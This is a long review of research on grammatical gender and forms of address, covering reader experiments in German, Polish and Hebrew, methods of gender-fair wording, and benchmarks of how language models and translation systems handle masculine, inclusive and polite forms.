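Masculine nouns are still less firmly tied to men than feminine nouns are to women. The same review describes a German experiment in which people objected less to "the teacher is my sister" with a masculine word for "teacher" than to "the teacher is my brother" with a feminine one, though they objected to both.

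Knowing that "he" can refer to anyone does not ensure that people read it that way. In a 1984 American study that Gygax and colleagues describe in their 2009 article, 84% of college students knew this rule, but when they wrote a story about a child introduced as "he", only 21% of the stories were about a girl.

Research in Norwegian suggests that the habit can persist after the language changes. Over about thirty years, Norwegian largely dropped feminine job titles and kept the old masculine form for everyone. Two of the same researchers repeated the 2008 experiment with Norwegian students born after this policy began. The students followed the stereotypes for "male" and "female" jobs but still leaned towards men for the neutral nouns, which the researchers called an "aftertaste" of the older grammar.

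### How much the masculine itself contributes

Many of the early experiments were too small to give a precise estimate. In one from 2001, 90 Germans named celebrities in several categories. Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues (2024) repeated it in *Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, with twelve laboratories and 2,697 participants in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They asked participants to name up to three politicians, three singers and so on, varied the form of the noun, and counted how many women were named.

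In the closest repeat of the original study, each participant named twelve people. Those who saw the masculine plural named 2.5 women on average. Those who saw a pair of nouns, as in "female singers and male singers", named 3.6, and those who saw a single noun with a capital I before the feminine ending, as in *SängerInnen*, named 5.5. The difference between the masculine and the two alternatives combined was 0.84 standard deviations, which psychologists usually count as large. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on people's politics or attitude to gender-inclusive language.

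This comparison overstates the effect of the masculine, because both alternatives draw attention to women. About 8% of those who saw the capital I named only women, mostly because they thought the question asked for women. The neutral wording, also tested, is a fairer comparison. In the full sample, people named about 19% more women after the neutral wording than after the masculine. The difference did not appear in every category; for television hosts, both sexes named very slightly more women after the masculine.

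Much of the remaining difference came from people who read the masculine form as meaning only men. Of those who saw it, 12% named no women, and most people who named none said they thought the question asked for men. When the researchers excluded everyone who had read a form as referring only to men or only to women, the difference between masculine and neutral wording was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the masculine form badly misleads a minority of readers and has little effect on the rest. That doesn't make it harmless, since its critics object to exactly this misreading.

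Some experiments have found no effect, including a 1983 study of English pronouns and a 2018 eye-tracking study of the Dutch *zijn* ("his"), both mentioned by Szuba, Redl and de Hoop (2022) in *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*. The task may explain part of the disagreement. *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* notes that judging a sentence takes more conscious thought than reading it, so the two can give different results. Masculine nouns in Dutch do seem to have an effect. When Roos and De Mulder (2025) asked 130 people to name the first three people who came to mind in a category such as singers, participants named fewer people who weren't men if the question used a masculine noun than if it used a masculine–feminine pair.

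There is also some evidence that the wording affects decisions. In a simulated German hiring task that Szuba and colleagues describe, people judged women a worse fit for senior jobs when the job title was masculine than when it gave both the masculine and feminine forms, although Brohmer and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. In a French study of 14- and 15-year-olds, both girls and boys felt more capable of training for a job when its description used both forms. If the masculine simply favoured boys at girls' expense, the boys should have felt less capable.

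### Masculine address to one woman

Szuba and colleagues give the example of a lost-cat poster in Poland. The question "Have you seen this cat?" begins with *widziałeś* when addressed to a man and *widziałaś* when addressed to a woman. The writer usually chooses the masculine form or prints both, and readers understand that the poster is for any passer-by.

An assistant often knows little about its reader, but unlike a poster, it is addressing one person, often about something that person has just done. A woman who reads *miałeś rację*, the masculine form of "you were right" in Polish, can take the masculine as a default, as on a poster, or as a mistake about her.

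Szuba and colleagues tested whether women read masculine default forms differently from men. They had 82 Polish speakers, mostly students, read short stories that began "Imagine that…". After the opening sentence, participants pressed a button to see each new word. The key phrase was either "once you checked", with a masculine or feminine verb, or "after checking", which has no gender. The researchers expected readers to slow down at a verb that didn't match their own gender.

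In the experiment, women read masculine verbs about as fast as the genderless phrase, and men did the same with feminine verbs. But people read verbs that matched their own gender faster, so masculine address put women at a disadvantage relative to men. The experiment cannot show whether a match helps or a mismatch hurts, because the genderless phrase may have been slower to read for other reasons. All participants read the masculine stories before the feminine ones, so practice complicates the comparison.

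Polish convention allows writers to address an unknown reader with a masculine verb but never a feminine one. This made no difference at the verb, where a mismatch between the verb's gender and the reader's affected men and women about equally. But both sexes read the next word more slowly after a feminine verb than after the genderless phrase. Szuba and colleagues suggest that readers may first judge whether the verb fits them and later whether it fits the convention, or that feminine verbs may be read more slowly because they are less common, but they call both explanations speculative.

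### The Hebrew maths experiment

In 2021, two Israeli researchers published an experiment on whether the form of address affects what people do. They gave 963 adults from a representative online panel six university-entrance maths questions with no time limit. The instructions used either the masculine or the feminine singular of the verb "answer", chosen at random. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers among the 759 participants who were native speakers born in Israel.

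| | Masculine instructions | Feminine instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 54.5 | 59.5 |
| Men | 70.1 | 64.0 |

When everyone read the masculine form, women scored about 15 points below men. When women read the feminine form and men read the masculine, the gap was about 10 points. Women scored five points higher with the feminine form, which is 0.3 of a question on a six-question test.

The evidence for that difference is weak. If the wording had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large between the two groups of women about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The figure was 13% in the researchers' main statistical model, and about 7% after they adjusted for the participants' backgrounds. The results for men were somewhat stronger but also borderline. The effects on women and men went in opposite directions, and that contrast is harder to attribute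 to chance than either effect alone.

When the instructions were feminine, women also spent 1.2 minutes longer on the test and men spent 1.4 minutes less. The researchers suggest that women who read masculine instructions find it harder to see themselves as typical test takers, and so make less effort. In a questionnaire after the test, participants of both sexes agreed slightly more that "science is for men" if they had read the masculine instructions (an average of 5.03 versus 4.84 on a seven-point scale). A test of automatic associations between gender and science showed no difference.

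Their other proposed explanation is stereotype threat, in which reminding people of a negative stereotype about their group makes them perform worse. They examined this in a second experiment with a reading test about empathy, where the stereotype favours women. Women did better with masculine instructions, scoring 56.6 against 51.0. This fits the idea that masculine address brings stereotypes to mind, but not the simpler explanation that women try less because they feel excluded.

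A third experiment used a word game with no obvious link to either sex. Women again did better with feminine instructions, though the difference was borderline. The researchers attribute this to a general stereotype of men as more competent. They say they predicted all three results, but an explanation that allows for both gains and losses is hard to refute.

### The entrance test

Real exams provide a much larger test. Israel's National Institute of Testing and Evaluation runs the Psychometric Entrance Test, which universities use for admissions. Until December 2009, its Hebrew instructions addressed each test taker in the masculine singular, so "write" was *ktov* rather than the feminine *kitvi*. The institute then switched to the masculine plural, *kitvu*, which Hebrew speakers generally understand to include women.

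Cohen, Karelitz and colleagues (2023), in *Gender-Neutral Language and Gender Disparities*, studied sections of the test that the institute had used both before and after the change. Their data cover 154,265 people who took the test for the first time between 2000 and 2012, of whom 45,082 answered one of nine repeated maths sections. Only some questions address the test taker, and the researchers used the others for comparison. In simplified form, they calculated

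effect = (W₁ − W₀) − (M₁ − M₀)

where W is the change in women's percentage of correct answers after the switch, and M is the change in men's. The subscript 1 stands for questions whose address changed, and 0 for questions that never addressed the reader.

The new wording raised women's maths results by 1.5 percentage points. Men's results did not change measurably, and neither sex's results changed on verbal questions. Cohen and colleagues put the gender gap at about eight points and conclude that the new wording closed a fifth of it.

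The 1.5-point effect applies only to the affected questions, about two in each maths section. Across two questions, it adds 0.03 of a correct answer per woman, or one extra correct answer for every 33 women who take a section. The true effect could be larger if the new wording also helped women on the other questions, because the calculation would miss any general improvement.

The design rules out several other explanations. The questions were the same before and after, so they had not become easier. The researchers compared each person's answers with one another, so having better-prepared women in later years would not be enough to produce the result. They also allowed for tiredness towards the end of a section, separately for men and women, and left out people retaking the test, who might skip the instructions.

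The best check comes from Hebrew spelling. Some of the old instructions used words such as "you must", which is pronounced *alecha* to a man and *alayich* to a woman but spelled the same. A woman could read those instructions as addressed to her even before the 2009 switch, and the switch had no measurable effect where they were used. If the same holds for an assistant, the past-tense "you were right", which is also spelled the same for a man (*tzadakta*) and a woman (*tzadakt*), should cause less trouble in writing than a visibly masculine present-tense form.

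Chance is harder to rule out. The result is less certain than the number of test takers suggests, because it depends on only about 18 questions. Cohen and colleagues repeatedly picked two maths questions at random and recalculated the effect as if the form of address in those questions had changed. They report only that fewer than 10% of 1,000 attempts gave an effect larger than the real one, a looser limit than the usual 5%. The study also did not measure anxiety or attention, so its result is consistent with stereotype threat but does not show that stereotype threat was the cause.

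### Whether women get used to it

Israeli women often hear masculine forms, and those who have heard them all their lives may hardly notice them. In his recordings of Hebrew conversation, Levon found that speakers used masculine forms for 86% of plural pronouns that referred to particular women, such as "they" for a group of female friends. But they used a masculine pronoun for a single woman only twice in 542 cases. Masculine plurals for women are ordinary Hebrew, which helps to explain why the institute's new wording could seem neutral.

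Levon's figures cover speech about women, not speech addressed to them. He also notes that Hebrew speakers normally use the masculine for a general "you", even in a sentence like "One day you realize you're a mother". Women are therefore used to a masculine singular "you" when it means people in general, and exam instructions use "you" in nearly that sense. "You were right" in a chat is different because it refers to one person's answer.

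Familiarity with masculine address does not seem to have removed its effect in the 2021 maths experiment. Among women who had immigrated to Israel, feminine address made about one point less difference for each year older they were when they arrived. If women got used to masculine address, those who had grown up with it should have been the least affected. This result is also borderline, and people with weaker Hebrew may pay less attention to verb endings.

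### From exams to chats

None of these experiments measured how an assistant's form of address affects users. The effect may be weaker than in an exam, which puts people under pressure on a subject with a strong stereotype and gives them no chance to object to the wording. Someone asking an assistant for a recipe is under less pressure and can correct it or ignore the masculine verb form. But the effect may also be stronger, because a woman may use an assistant every day for years, while an exam lasts a few hours, and a masculine form in a personal reply is harder to read as a general "you".

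The evidence closest to the use of an assistant may come from questionnaires, which have no right answers. In a 2015 experiment that Cohen and colleagues cite, women filled in a questionnaire about their motivation to study. Those who read a version that addressed them in the masculine reported valuing the work less than those who read a neutral version. But an assistant, unlike a questionnaire, responds to what a woman has just written.

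A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign Polish- or Hebrew-speaking users to get masculine, feminine or neutral replies with otherwise identical content, then compare how often users in each group correct the assistant, how long they persist with a difficult task and whether they come back.

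## Gender-fair wording: the methods, the dispute and what models write

Gender-fair language is wording meant to include people of all genders. Some writers use only existing words for this, while others put a character inside a word or adopt a new ending. An assistant that writes in French, German, Spanish or Hebrew has to pick one of these methods, or the masculine, almost every time it mentions people whose gender it doesn't know.

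### The methods and what they cost

German writers use at least four methods of gender-fair wording. Pranav, Hackenbuchner and colleagues (2025) illustrate them with the word for "students" in *Glitter*, a collection of passages for testing English–German translation.

| Method | "Students" | Characters | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | *Studenten* | 9 | As written |
| Neutral rewording | *Studierende* | 11 | As written |
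| Paired forms | *Studentinnen und Studenten* | 26 | As written |
| Gender star | *Student\*innen* | 13 | With a short pause at the star |
| ens-form | *Studens* | 7 | As written, if the listener knows the form |

The neutral *Studierende* means "people who are studying". It works well in the German plural, where neither the article nor the ending shows gender. But the singular article does show gender, so *der Studierende* is a man and *die Studierende* a woman. Italian articles can show gender in the plural too. Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning About Gender* that "the participants" is *i partecipanti* for men and *le partecipanti* for women.

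Neutral rewording also takes more thought than the other methods, because it has no fixed procedure. For *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) had three professional translators per language reword the same 200 sentences from the European Parliament. In German, Spanish and Greek, the translators chose identical wording only 9% to 15% of the time. Some of their rewordings also changed the meaning slightly. For "Pensioners are in favour", one Spanish translator replaced *Los pensionistas están a favor* with *Hay pensionistas que están a favor*, which means "There are pensioners who are in favour". Another wrote *Las personas pensionistas*, which keeps the meaning but is longer.

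Paired forms are easy to understand, and they mention women explicitly. But they are the longest option, especially in the singular, where articles and pronouns need pairs too, and they mention only women and men.

The gender star goes before the feminine ending, as in *Student\*innen*, and stands for people who are neither male nor female. Some writers prefer a colon or an underscore. A speaker who doesn't pause at the star says *Studentinnen*, which means female students. Screen readers, which read text aloud to blind people, may say "star", pause or skip the character, depending on their settings. The German Federation of the Blind and Partially Sighted advises against such characters for this reason, but recommends the star to anyone who still wants to use one of them.

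The star fits badly where the feminine form changes the stem, as in *Tierarzt* (male vet) and *Tierärztin* (female vet). *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (Bartl, Murphy and Leavy, 2025) uses the plural *Tierärzt\*innen*, although *Tierärzt* is not a German word. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) keeps the masculine stem in the singular, *Tierarzt\*in*. The article also needs a starred form, such as *der\*die*.

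The ens-form takes its ending from the middle of *Mensch*, "human being". It is short and pronounceable, but readers have to learn it. They also have to learn neopronouns (new pronouns) such as the German *xier*, which becomes *xien* or *xiem* depending on its role in the sentence.

The French neopronoun *iel* combines *il* ("he") and *elle* ("she"). Words that agree with it also need a gender-fair form, and many writers make one by putting a point before the feminine ending, as in *étudiant·e*. In *FairTranslate*, an English–French test by Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025), "This dietitian is known" becomes *Ce.tte diététicien.ne est reconnu.e*. *Reconnu* and *reconnue* sound the same, but *ce* and *cette* do not, so anyone reading the sentence aloud has to decide how to pronounce it. French writers also use slashes, hyphens and capitals, as well as alternatives to *iel* such as *al* and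 *ul*. Jourdan and colleagues quote a description of all this as a "graphic tumult".

In Spanish, some speakers replace the masculine *-o* and feminine *-a* with *-e*. *Todos* ("everyone") becomes *todes*, and *¿Estás seguro?* ("Are you sure?") becomes *¿Estás segure?* The ending adds no length and is easy to say. It doesn't always produce a distinct form, since the masculine word for "this" is already *este*. Sometimes the spelling also has to change, as when *amigo* ("friend") becomes *amigue*, with a *u* to keep the hard *g*.

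In Hebrew, a full stop before the feminine ending gives *tzodek.et* for "you are right". The mixed form is compact in Hebrew script, where the feminine ending adds one letter, but a speaker has to say one form or both. A sentence may need several of these full stops.

### The public dispute

Supporters of gender-fair language argue that it makes women more visible. German naming experiments by Brohmer and colleagues give some evidence for this, since participants thought of more women after gender-fair wording than after the masculine. Supporters also argue that it is more accurate, because a masculine plural leaves it unclear whether a group includes women. For non-binary people, the argument is about being referred to correctly. Mewes and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that misgendering can cause people significant harm.

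These aims can conflict. Paired forms make women visible but leave out non-binary people. Neutral rewording leaves nobody out, but it doesn't make any group visible. People who object to the masculine may therefore disagree about what should replace it.

Opponents of gender-fair wording often say that it makes texts harder to read. *For reasons of intelligibility* describes a test in which 86 German speakers read a made-up medicine leaflet in a masculine version and two gender-fair ones. Men remembered about as much from each version but rated the masculine one best. A test with a short leaflet is weak evidence about a contract full of gender stars, or about readers still learning German.

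Opponents also argue that grammatical gender is not social gender. The German *Person* is feminine even when the person is a man, so a masculine noun need not refer to a man either. This is a good argument about words like *Person*, which have only one form, but it is weaker for *Student*, which has a feminine counterpart. Readers do sometimes understand the masculine as including women. *Welche Geschlechtsvorstellungen erzeugen nicht-referenzielle (generische) Maskulina?* reports an online experiment in which German speakers supplied first names for people in sentences with masculine nouns. They were more likely to think of women when the noun was plural or the role was stereotypically female, such as a cat owner. Singular nouns for stereotypically male roles, such as programmer, mostly brought men to mind. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2025) note in *Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina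 im Sprachgebrauch* that researchers have studied how readers interpret such masculines much more than how the German press uses them.

The remaining objection is that a language should develop through the habits of its speakers, without employers, universities or software companies imposing changes. Supporters of gender-fair wording reply that schools already teach the masculine rule, and that a ban on the star is an imposition too. Experiments on readers cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about who may set the rules.

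### What official bodies accept

The Council for German Orthography maintains the official spelling rules for German-speaking countries and regions, which bind schools and public authorities but not private writers. In 2023 it decided that the star and similar characters inside words do not belong to the core of German spelling. It cited unsolved grammatical problems, such as how to repeat articles, but also said that texts should address everyone with respect.

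Bavaria has had a stricter rule since April 2024. It forbids its authorities, schools and universities to use the star, colon or underscore for gender-fair wording in official writing, but still allows paired forms and neutral rewording.

The Académie française, which guards the French language, called inclusive writing a "mortal peril" in 2017. It objects mainly to marks inside words, and in 2019 it accepted feminine job titles after resisting them for decades. Jourdan and colleagues link its recommendations to the tradition of treating the French masculine as neutral, which they see as one reason models prefer the masculine. The Academy of the Hebrew Language also treats the masculine as the unmarked form, which can refer to anyone. The Royal Spanish Academy rejects *-e* on similar grounds.

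### What models write without special instructions

Most tests of gender-fair output use translation, but Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, studied answers to ordinary French requests. They filtered out requests about particular people and sent the rest to six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Small 3. At least one masculine generic appeared in 27.57% of answers when the request contained none, and in 78.55% when it did contain one.

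This jump exaggerates how much the models copy the user's wording, because a request that mentions people is more likely to get an answer that mentions people. A better measure is the share of masculine generics among nouns for people in the answers. Depending on the model, that share was 54% to 59% for the first kind of request and 77% to 80% for the second, so the user's wording still seems to matter a good deal. Neutral nouns such as *personne* fell from 15–18% to 5–9%. Inclusive forms such as *il ou elle* ("he or she") or *danseur·euses* ("dancers") stayed below 1% throughout. No model used a neopronoun except to explain what one was.

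French people write in much the same way. In two sets of human answers, 61% and 65% of the nouns for people were masculine generics, slightly more than in the models' answers, and inclusive forms were again below 1%. The models' answers were more likely than those in one human set to contain at least one masculine generic, but that measure depends partly on how often the answers mention people. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that the models are more or less traditional than French writers.

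Machine translation systems write more formally and mostly use the masculine. Pranav and colleagues collected 909 English passages of up to four sentences, each with a plural noun such as "colleagues". Professional translators then wrote German versions with neutral rewording, the star and the ens-form wherever possible. The team checked by hand how two systems, the commercial Vesuvius and the open-weight EuroLLM 9B, translated each noun without any instruction about gender. Where the passage didn't indicate gender, both systems used the masculine 84% of the time and a neutral word 7% to 8% of the time, and they rarely used other gender-fair forms.

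Even when it was clear from the English that a group included all genders, the systems used the masculine in more than 80% of passages. When it was clear that the group consisted of women, Vesuvius used the feminine only 52% of the time and EuroLLM 40%. Failing to use the feminine there is an error whatever one's view of gender-fair language, since even a German who defends the masculine generic would expect a feminine noun for a group of women.

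The French results are similar. Jourdan and colleagues wrote 13 sentences for each of 62 occupations, made masculine, feminine and inclusive versions of each, and asked four open-weight models to translate the English into French. Given a plain request, the models produced an inclusive form in at most 5 of the 806 sentences labelled inclusive. However, 310 of the 806 contain no pronoun or other clue to gender in English, so a masculine translation is not clearly a mistake. The other 496 use "they" for one person, and nearly all of their translations lost that information.

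Neopronouns are hard for models even when the sentence strongly hints at them. Mewes and colleagues asked seven models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to choose among four German pronouns for a person with a known occupation. After a masculine or feminine noun, the models nearly always chose the matching pronoun. After a gender-neutral noun such as *dier Tierarzt\*in*, they almost never chose *xier* or the other neopronoun, *en*, unless an earlier sentence had used it for that person. They could then repeat it, but they often made mistakes when there was also a sentence about somebody else with different pronouns, mostly by copying that person's pronoun. Human readers made no mistakes on a sample of 600 items.

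### What instructions change

A user or developer can ask for gender-fair language, and this has an effect. Schmidt and Hess tested German output in *Tackling the Generic Masculine*. Doyen and Todirascu report that a strict instruction to be gender-neutral substantially increased neutral and mixed forms. Using such forms only where they fit is harder.

In the French test, the most successful instruction raised the number of inclusive translations by Llama 3.3 70B from 0 to 86 out of 806. It told the model to be unbiased and listed forms such as *iel*, but also told it to use them "only if explicitly requested" and to keep to the ordinary masculine or feminine otherwise. Jourdan and colleagues added this restriction because the models would otherwise put every sentence in an inclusive form. The low score is therefore partly a result of the restriction and doesn't show that the models couldn't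 write the forms.

Pranav and colleagues saw the same tendency in German. They tried five kinds of instruction, from a simple request to a three-step conversation in which the model translated, analysed and revised. EuroLLM mostly kept using gendered forms. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B readily used gender-fair forms, even where the passage made the gender clear. In Wikipedia passages of that kind, Gemma used a gendered form 22% to 39% of the time and Qwen 9% to 25%. The correct rate would be roughly 85% rather than 100%, because some of the passages described mixed groups.

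All three models were more likely to use gender-fair forms in passages on LGBTQ+ topics, even where the gender was stated. Even supporters of gender-fair language may consider this a fault, because using *Patient\*innen* in a text about transgender women fails to identify them as women.

Savoldi and colleagues tested separately whether models can identify when neutral wording is appropriate and whether they can produce it. Their benchmark, mGeNTE, has 1,500 English sentences for each of four target languages: German, Greek, Italian and Spanish. Only half of the sentences indicate a person's gender. Five open-weight models had to label each sentence "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly, with four worked examples in the prompt.

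The models labelled the sentences well, with average scores of 0.83 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, but were much less reliable at writing neutral translations. After labelling a sentence "neutral", most of them often translated it with gendered words, in many cases more than half the time. Qwen 2.5 72B did best overall, and detailed guidelines helped the larger models most. Greek and Italian were harder than German and Spanish.

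The good labelling may also rest on a simple shortcut. When the researchers traced which parts of the prompt influenced Qwen, they found that it seemed to rely on words such as "he" and "she" and to default to "neutral" if there were none. The label had about the same influence on neutral translations as on gendered ones, so in effect the model did not use the label when translating.

A model that reasons before answering can do better. Di Natale and colleagues took 272 Italian sentences based on administrative and legal texts from South Tyrol, a bilingual region of Italy where official translators must follow local rules on wording. Each sentence used one of 12 gender-fair strategies. Seven named both men and women in various ways, such as *il lavoratore o la lavoratrice* ("the male or female worker"). The other five avoided the pair, for example by using a collective noun, an asterisk or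 the new ending *ə*. The researchers asked for German translations that went beyond "men and women".

DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, translated the key word suitably in 50.7% of cases, compared with 74.6% for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first. Both did better when the Italian avoided the pair. V3 succeeded with 80% of collective nouns and 70% of words with asterisks, but only 43% of words ending in *ə*. R1 succeeded with 84%, 90% and 83% respectively. Each strategy had only 20 to 30 sentences, so small differences between strategies mean little.

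The models' mistakes reflect difficulties in the grammar. In Italian, an asterisk replaces the gendered ending, while in German it goes between two parts of a word. R1 sometimes followed the Italian pattern in German, translating *tutt\** ("everyone") as *All\**. Both models also attached feminine articles to inclusive nouns, as in *eine Zeug:in* for "a witness". V3 translated *la guida*, a guide of any gender, as *der Führer*, a male guide. Even when the key word was right, about one sentence in seven had gendered wording elsewhere, and reasoning made no difference to this.

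Some of the other errors count as errors only under a strict standard. The researchers counted *Bürgerservice* ("citizens' service") as masculine because it contains *Bürger*, "male citizen". Many Germans who use the star in their own writing would probably accept the word.

Automatic scoring adds some uncertainty to these results. GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.1 each labelled 12% of the South Tyrol translations differently from people, and both missed most of the incoherent ones. Savoldi and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge their translations, and Pranav and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge their experiments with instructions, though both teams first checked the model's judgments against people's. The translations also come from models that date from early 2025 or before.

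### How models interpret inclusive forms

If a user writes *Akademiker\*innen* ("academics"), a model may still treat the group as men. Bartl and colleagues tested this with a German model of 7 billion parameters. They gave the model a sentence that referred to a group with one of eight forms of the noun, then measured how likely the model was to mention "men", "women" or "persons" in the next sentence.

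"Men" was the most likely word after every form, including the feminine plural. As supporters would hope, inclusive forms raised the probability of "women" and "persons" compared with the masculine, and the star raised the probability of "women" most. But the test is weak evidence of how the model represents the group's gender, since *Männer* may simply be a more likely word in those sentences. When the model wrote its own continuations, it was less biased towards men, often because it repeated the preceding noun.

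Image generators show a similar partial effect. For *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images*, Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert (2025) used DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 to generate pictures of people in scientific and technical jobs. The images were less male when the prompts used German paired forms instead of the masculine form, but men were still overrepresented. Results for social occupations were mixed.

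### Whether models' views match their wording

A model may recommend inclusive language when asked about it, then not use it in the next paragraph. Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, studied this in English with nine older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how likely each model was to choose words such as "congressperson" or singular "they", and varied how strongly the prompt drew attention to word choice.

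The GPT and Llama models generally used more of these forms when the prompt drew attention to wording, for instance by listing the alternatives, than when it gave only an ordinary sentence such as "Hayden left ___ computer on". The three smaller Flan-T5 models showed no clear pattern. The researchers note that people's views about language can likewise differ from what they habitually say.

Watson and colleagues also told the models to use "correct" or "natural" language. For singular "they", the results were closer to what the models wrote when told to sound conservative than when told to sound progressive. For job titles, the same comparison gave mixed results. But when the researchers replaced those two labels with descriptions of political attitudes, such as "traditional values" or avoiding misgendering, "correct" language was nearly always closer to the conservative side. A user who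 asks an assistant to make a text sound natural may therefore lose inclusive wording without asking for that.

Nobody seems to have run the same experiment in German or French, where an assistant would have many more words to keep consistent. The mGeNTE results suggest it would be worth doing, since the models tested there could label a sentence as needing neutral wording and then fail to write it neutrally.

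### Why every default takes a side

Suppose a German user asks for an email to a university's students without saying which wording they prefer. *Studenten* is familiar and short, but it follows a rule that one side of the dispute wants to abandon. *Student\*innen* follows the other side, and readers are likely to notice. *Lost in translation?* (Link, 2025) observes that using gender-fair German is often a highly conscious choice. If the assistant adds the star by default, the user could therefore appear to hold a view they have never expressed.

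The masculine form attracts less attention because it is still more common. That also makes it a safer guess about what an average user would have written, which is a reasonable argument for using it. But being common does not make it neutral, since its critics object to its being the normal choice. Paired forms are older and more widely accepted than the gender star, but using them is also a choice, because they mention only women and men.

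Neutral rewording comes closest to avoiding the dispute. *Studierende* breaks no spelling rule, is allowed in Bavarian schools and leaves nobody out. Many readers won't notice that the writer has avoided a gendered form, which is partly the aim. *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024) explains that the neutral reference translations in an earlier Italian benchmark had to be fluent so that readers would not find them intrusive.

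Still, a writer who regularly rewords sentences to avoid the masculine has accepted that the masculine is a problem. Someone who disagrees could object to an assistant doing this unasked, even if no single sentence is objectionable. Some supporters of reform will also be dissatisfied. *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024) classes neutral wording as a "conservative obscuration strategy", presumably because it uses existing words and hides gender instead of showing that a group is diverse. It recommends the strategy where gender is unknown or irrelevant, but not where the text gives a person's gender and that gender is relevant.

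Neutral rewording is a milder position than the alternatives, and it suits texts about unknown people better than texts about known ones. It works best when the user hasn't indicated a preference. If the user is an official in Bavaria who must avoid the gender star, or an employee whose company requires it, the assistant can follow that rule without deciding who is right about German grammar.

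## Choosing how politely to say "you"

Politeness is often harder to leave out of a sentence than gender. The polite form also depends on the relationship between two people, rather than on a fact about one of them, so an assistant has to make an assumption about itself as well as about the user.

### Power and solidarity

The classic account is Roger Brown and Albert Gilman's 1960 essay *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity*. It argues that in European languages with a T–V distinction, two facts about the speaker and listener determine whether the speaker uses the familiar form (T) or the polite one (V).

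Power, in their sense, is one person's ability to control another's behaviour, for example through age, wealth or office. It works in one direction, so the more powerful person says T and hears V in return. Solidarity is the closeness that comes from having something in common, such as a family, a school or a trade. It is mutual, so two people say T to each other if they share it and V if they don't.

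For some people the two rules give the same answer, and for others they clash.

| Person addressed | Form by power | Form by solidarity |
|---|---|---|
| A judge the speaker has never met | V | V |
| The speaker's younger brother | T | T |
| The speaker's mother | V | T |
| A waiter in a restaurant | T | V |

Brown and Gilman held that when power and solidarity conflicted, speakers usually chose the pronoun by power until well into the nineteenth century, and have mostly chosen it by solidarity since. A French speaker today normally says *tu* to her mother and *vous* to a waiter.

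Power and solidarity alone may not predict every choice. Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, mention later critics who thought the form also depends on the setting and the speaker's emotions, and so can change between the same two people.

In Bangla, the choice of "you" still depends a good deal on age and rank. *BANGLASOCIALBENCH* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) describes *apni* as the form for elders, people in authority and strangers, and *tumi* as the form for peers and, politely, for people below the speaker. An older neighbour can therefore say *tumi* to a student and expect *apni* back.

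### What an assistant does not know

An assistant often has no reliable information about the user's age or position. A conversation may contain clues, but they are weak. For example, a question about school maths could come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher.

The assistant's own position is even less clear because people haven't agreed on it. The user gives the instructions and can end the conversation at any time, so the assistant looks like a subordinate who should say V. But it may also be explaining a medical result to a user who knows much less about the subject. It shares no school or family with the user, though after months of daily conversation the user may have confided in it more than in most friends. It also represents a company, and companies have their own conventions for addressing customers. IKEA, for instance, says *du* to its German customers.

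People seem to have expectations about an assistant's rank. In the experiment reported in *Insights From a Study on Subtle Mimicry in Human-Agent Interaction* (Ungruh, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023), participants interviewed a computer-generated character about its tastes in music, art, food and film. Several objected to it having opinions, and some found it arrogant or egotistical, partly because it never asked them anything. The researchers suspect that the interview upset the usual balance of power, since most people know such agents as personal assistants that carry out commands.

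Two people who are unsure which form to use can agree on one. German custom is for the older or more senior person to offer the *du* and for the other to accept. This doesn't help an assistant much, because it's unclear whether a program counts as junior or senior to its user.

### *Tu* and *vous* from a health chatbot

*The Terms of "You(s)"* (Ollier, Nißen and von Wangenheim, 2022) tested the familiar and polite forms of "you" on 284 adults in Switzerland, 136 French speakers and 148 German speakers. Participants clicked through the opening of a conversation with Mia, a prototype chatbot from a Swiss health insurer. Mia used one of the two forms, chosen at random, and the text was otherwise identical. Participants then rated Mia on 11 measures, including trust, usefulness, how human it seemed and how likely they were to recommend it, and finally said which form they would prefer.

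French speakers leaned towards the polite form and German speakers towards the familiar one, averaging 7.18 and 4.72 on a scale from 1 (familiar) to 11 (polite). Both averages are fairly close to the midpoint of 6, so the difference was mild and neither group showed a consensus. Age and gender had no detectable effect on people's stated preferences.

The ratings did not follow these preferences. Neither form scored higher overall, and there was no sign that French speakers as a group rated Mia higher when it used *vous*, or German speakers when it used *du*. On nine of the 11 measures, the effect of the form depended on the combination of language, age and gender. The table shows how much the estimated recommendation score, on a ten-point scale, changes between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old. Each figure is the researchers' estimate for one year of age multiplied by 40.

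| Group | Familiar form | Polite form |
|---|---|---|
| French-speaking women | −2.7 | +2.7 |
| French-speaking men | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| German-speaking women | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| German-speaking men | −2.8 | +0.8 |

As one might expect, older German speakers liked *du* less than younger ones did, while all ages liked *Sie* about equally. Ollier and colleagues cite earlier research in which some older German speakers found an uninvited *du* provocative. The French results are more puzzling. Older women reacted well to *vous* and badly to *tu*. Older men gave lower scores when Mia said *vous*, even though French-speaking men had not said they preferred *tu*. The researchers' interpretation is that people's stated preferences differed from their reactions.

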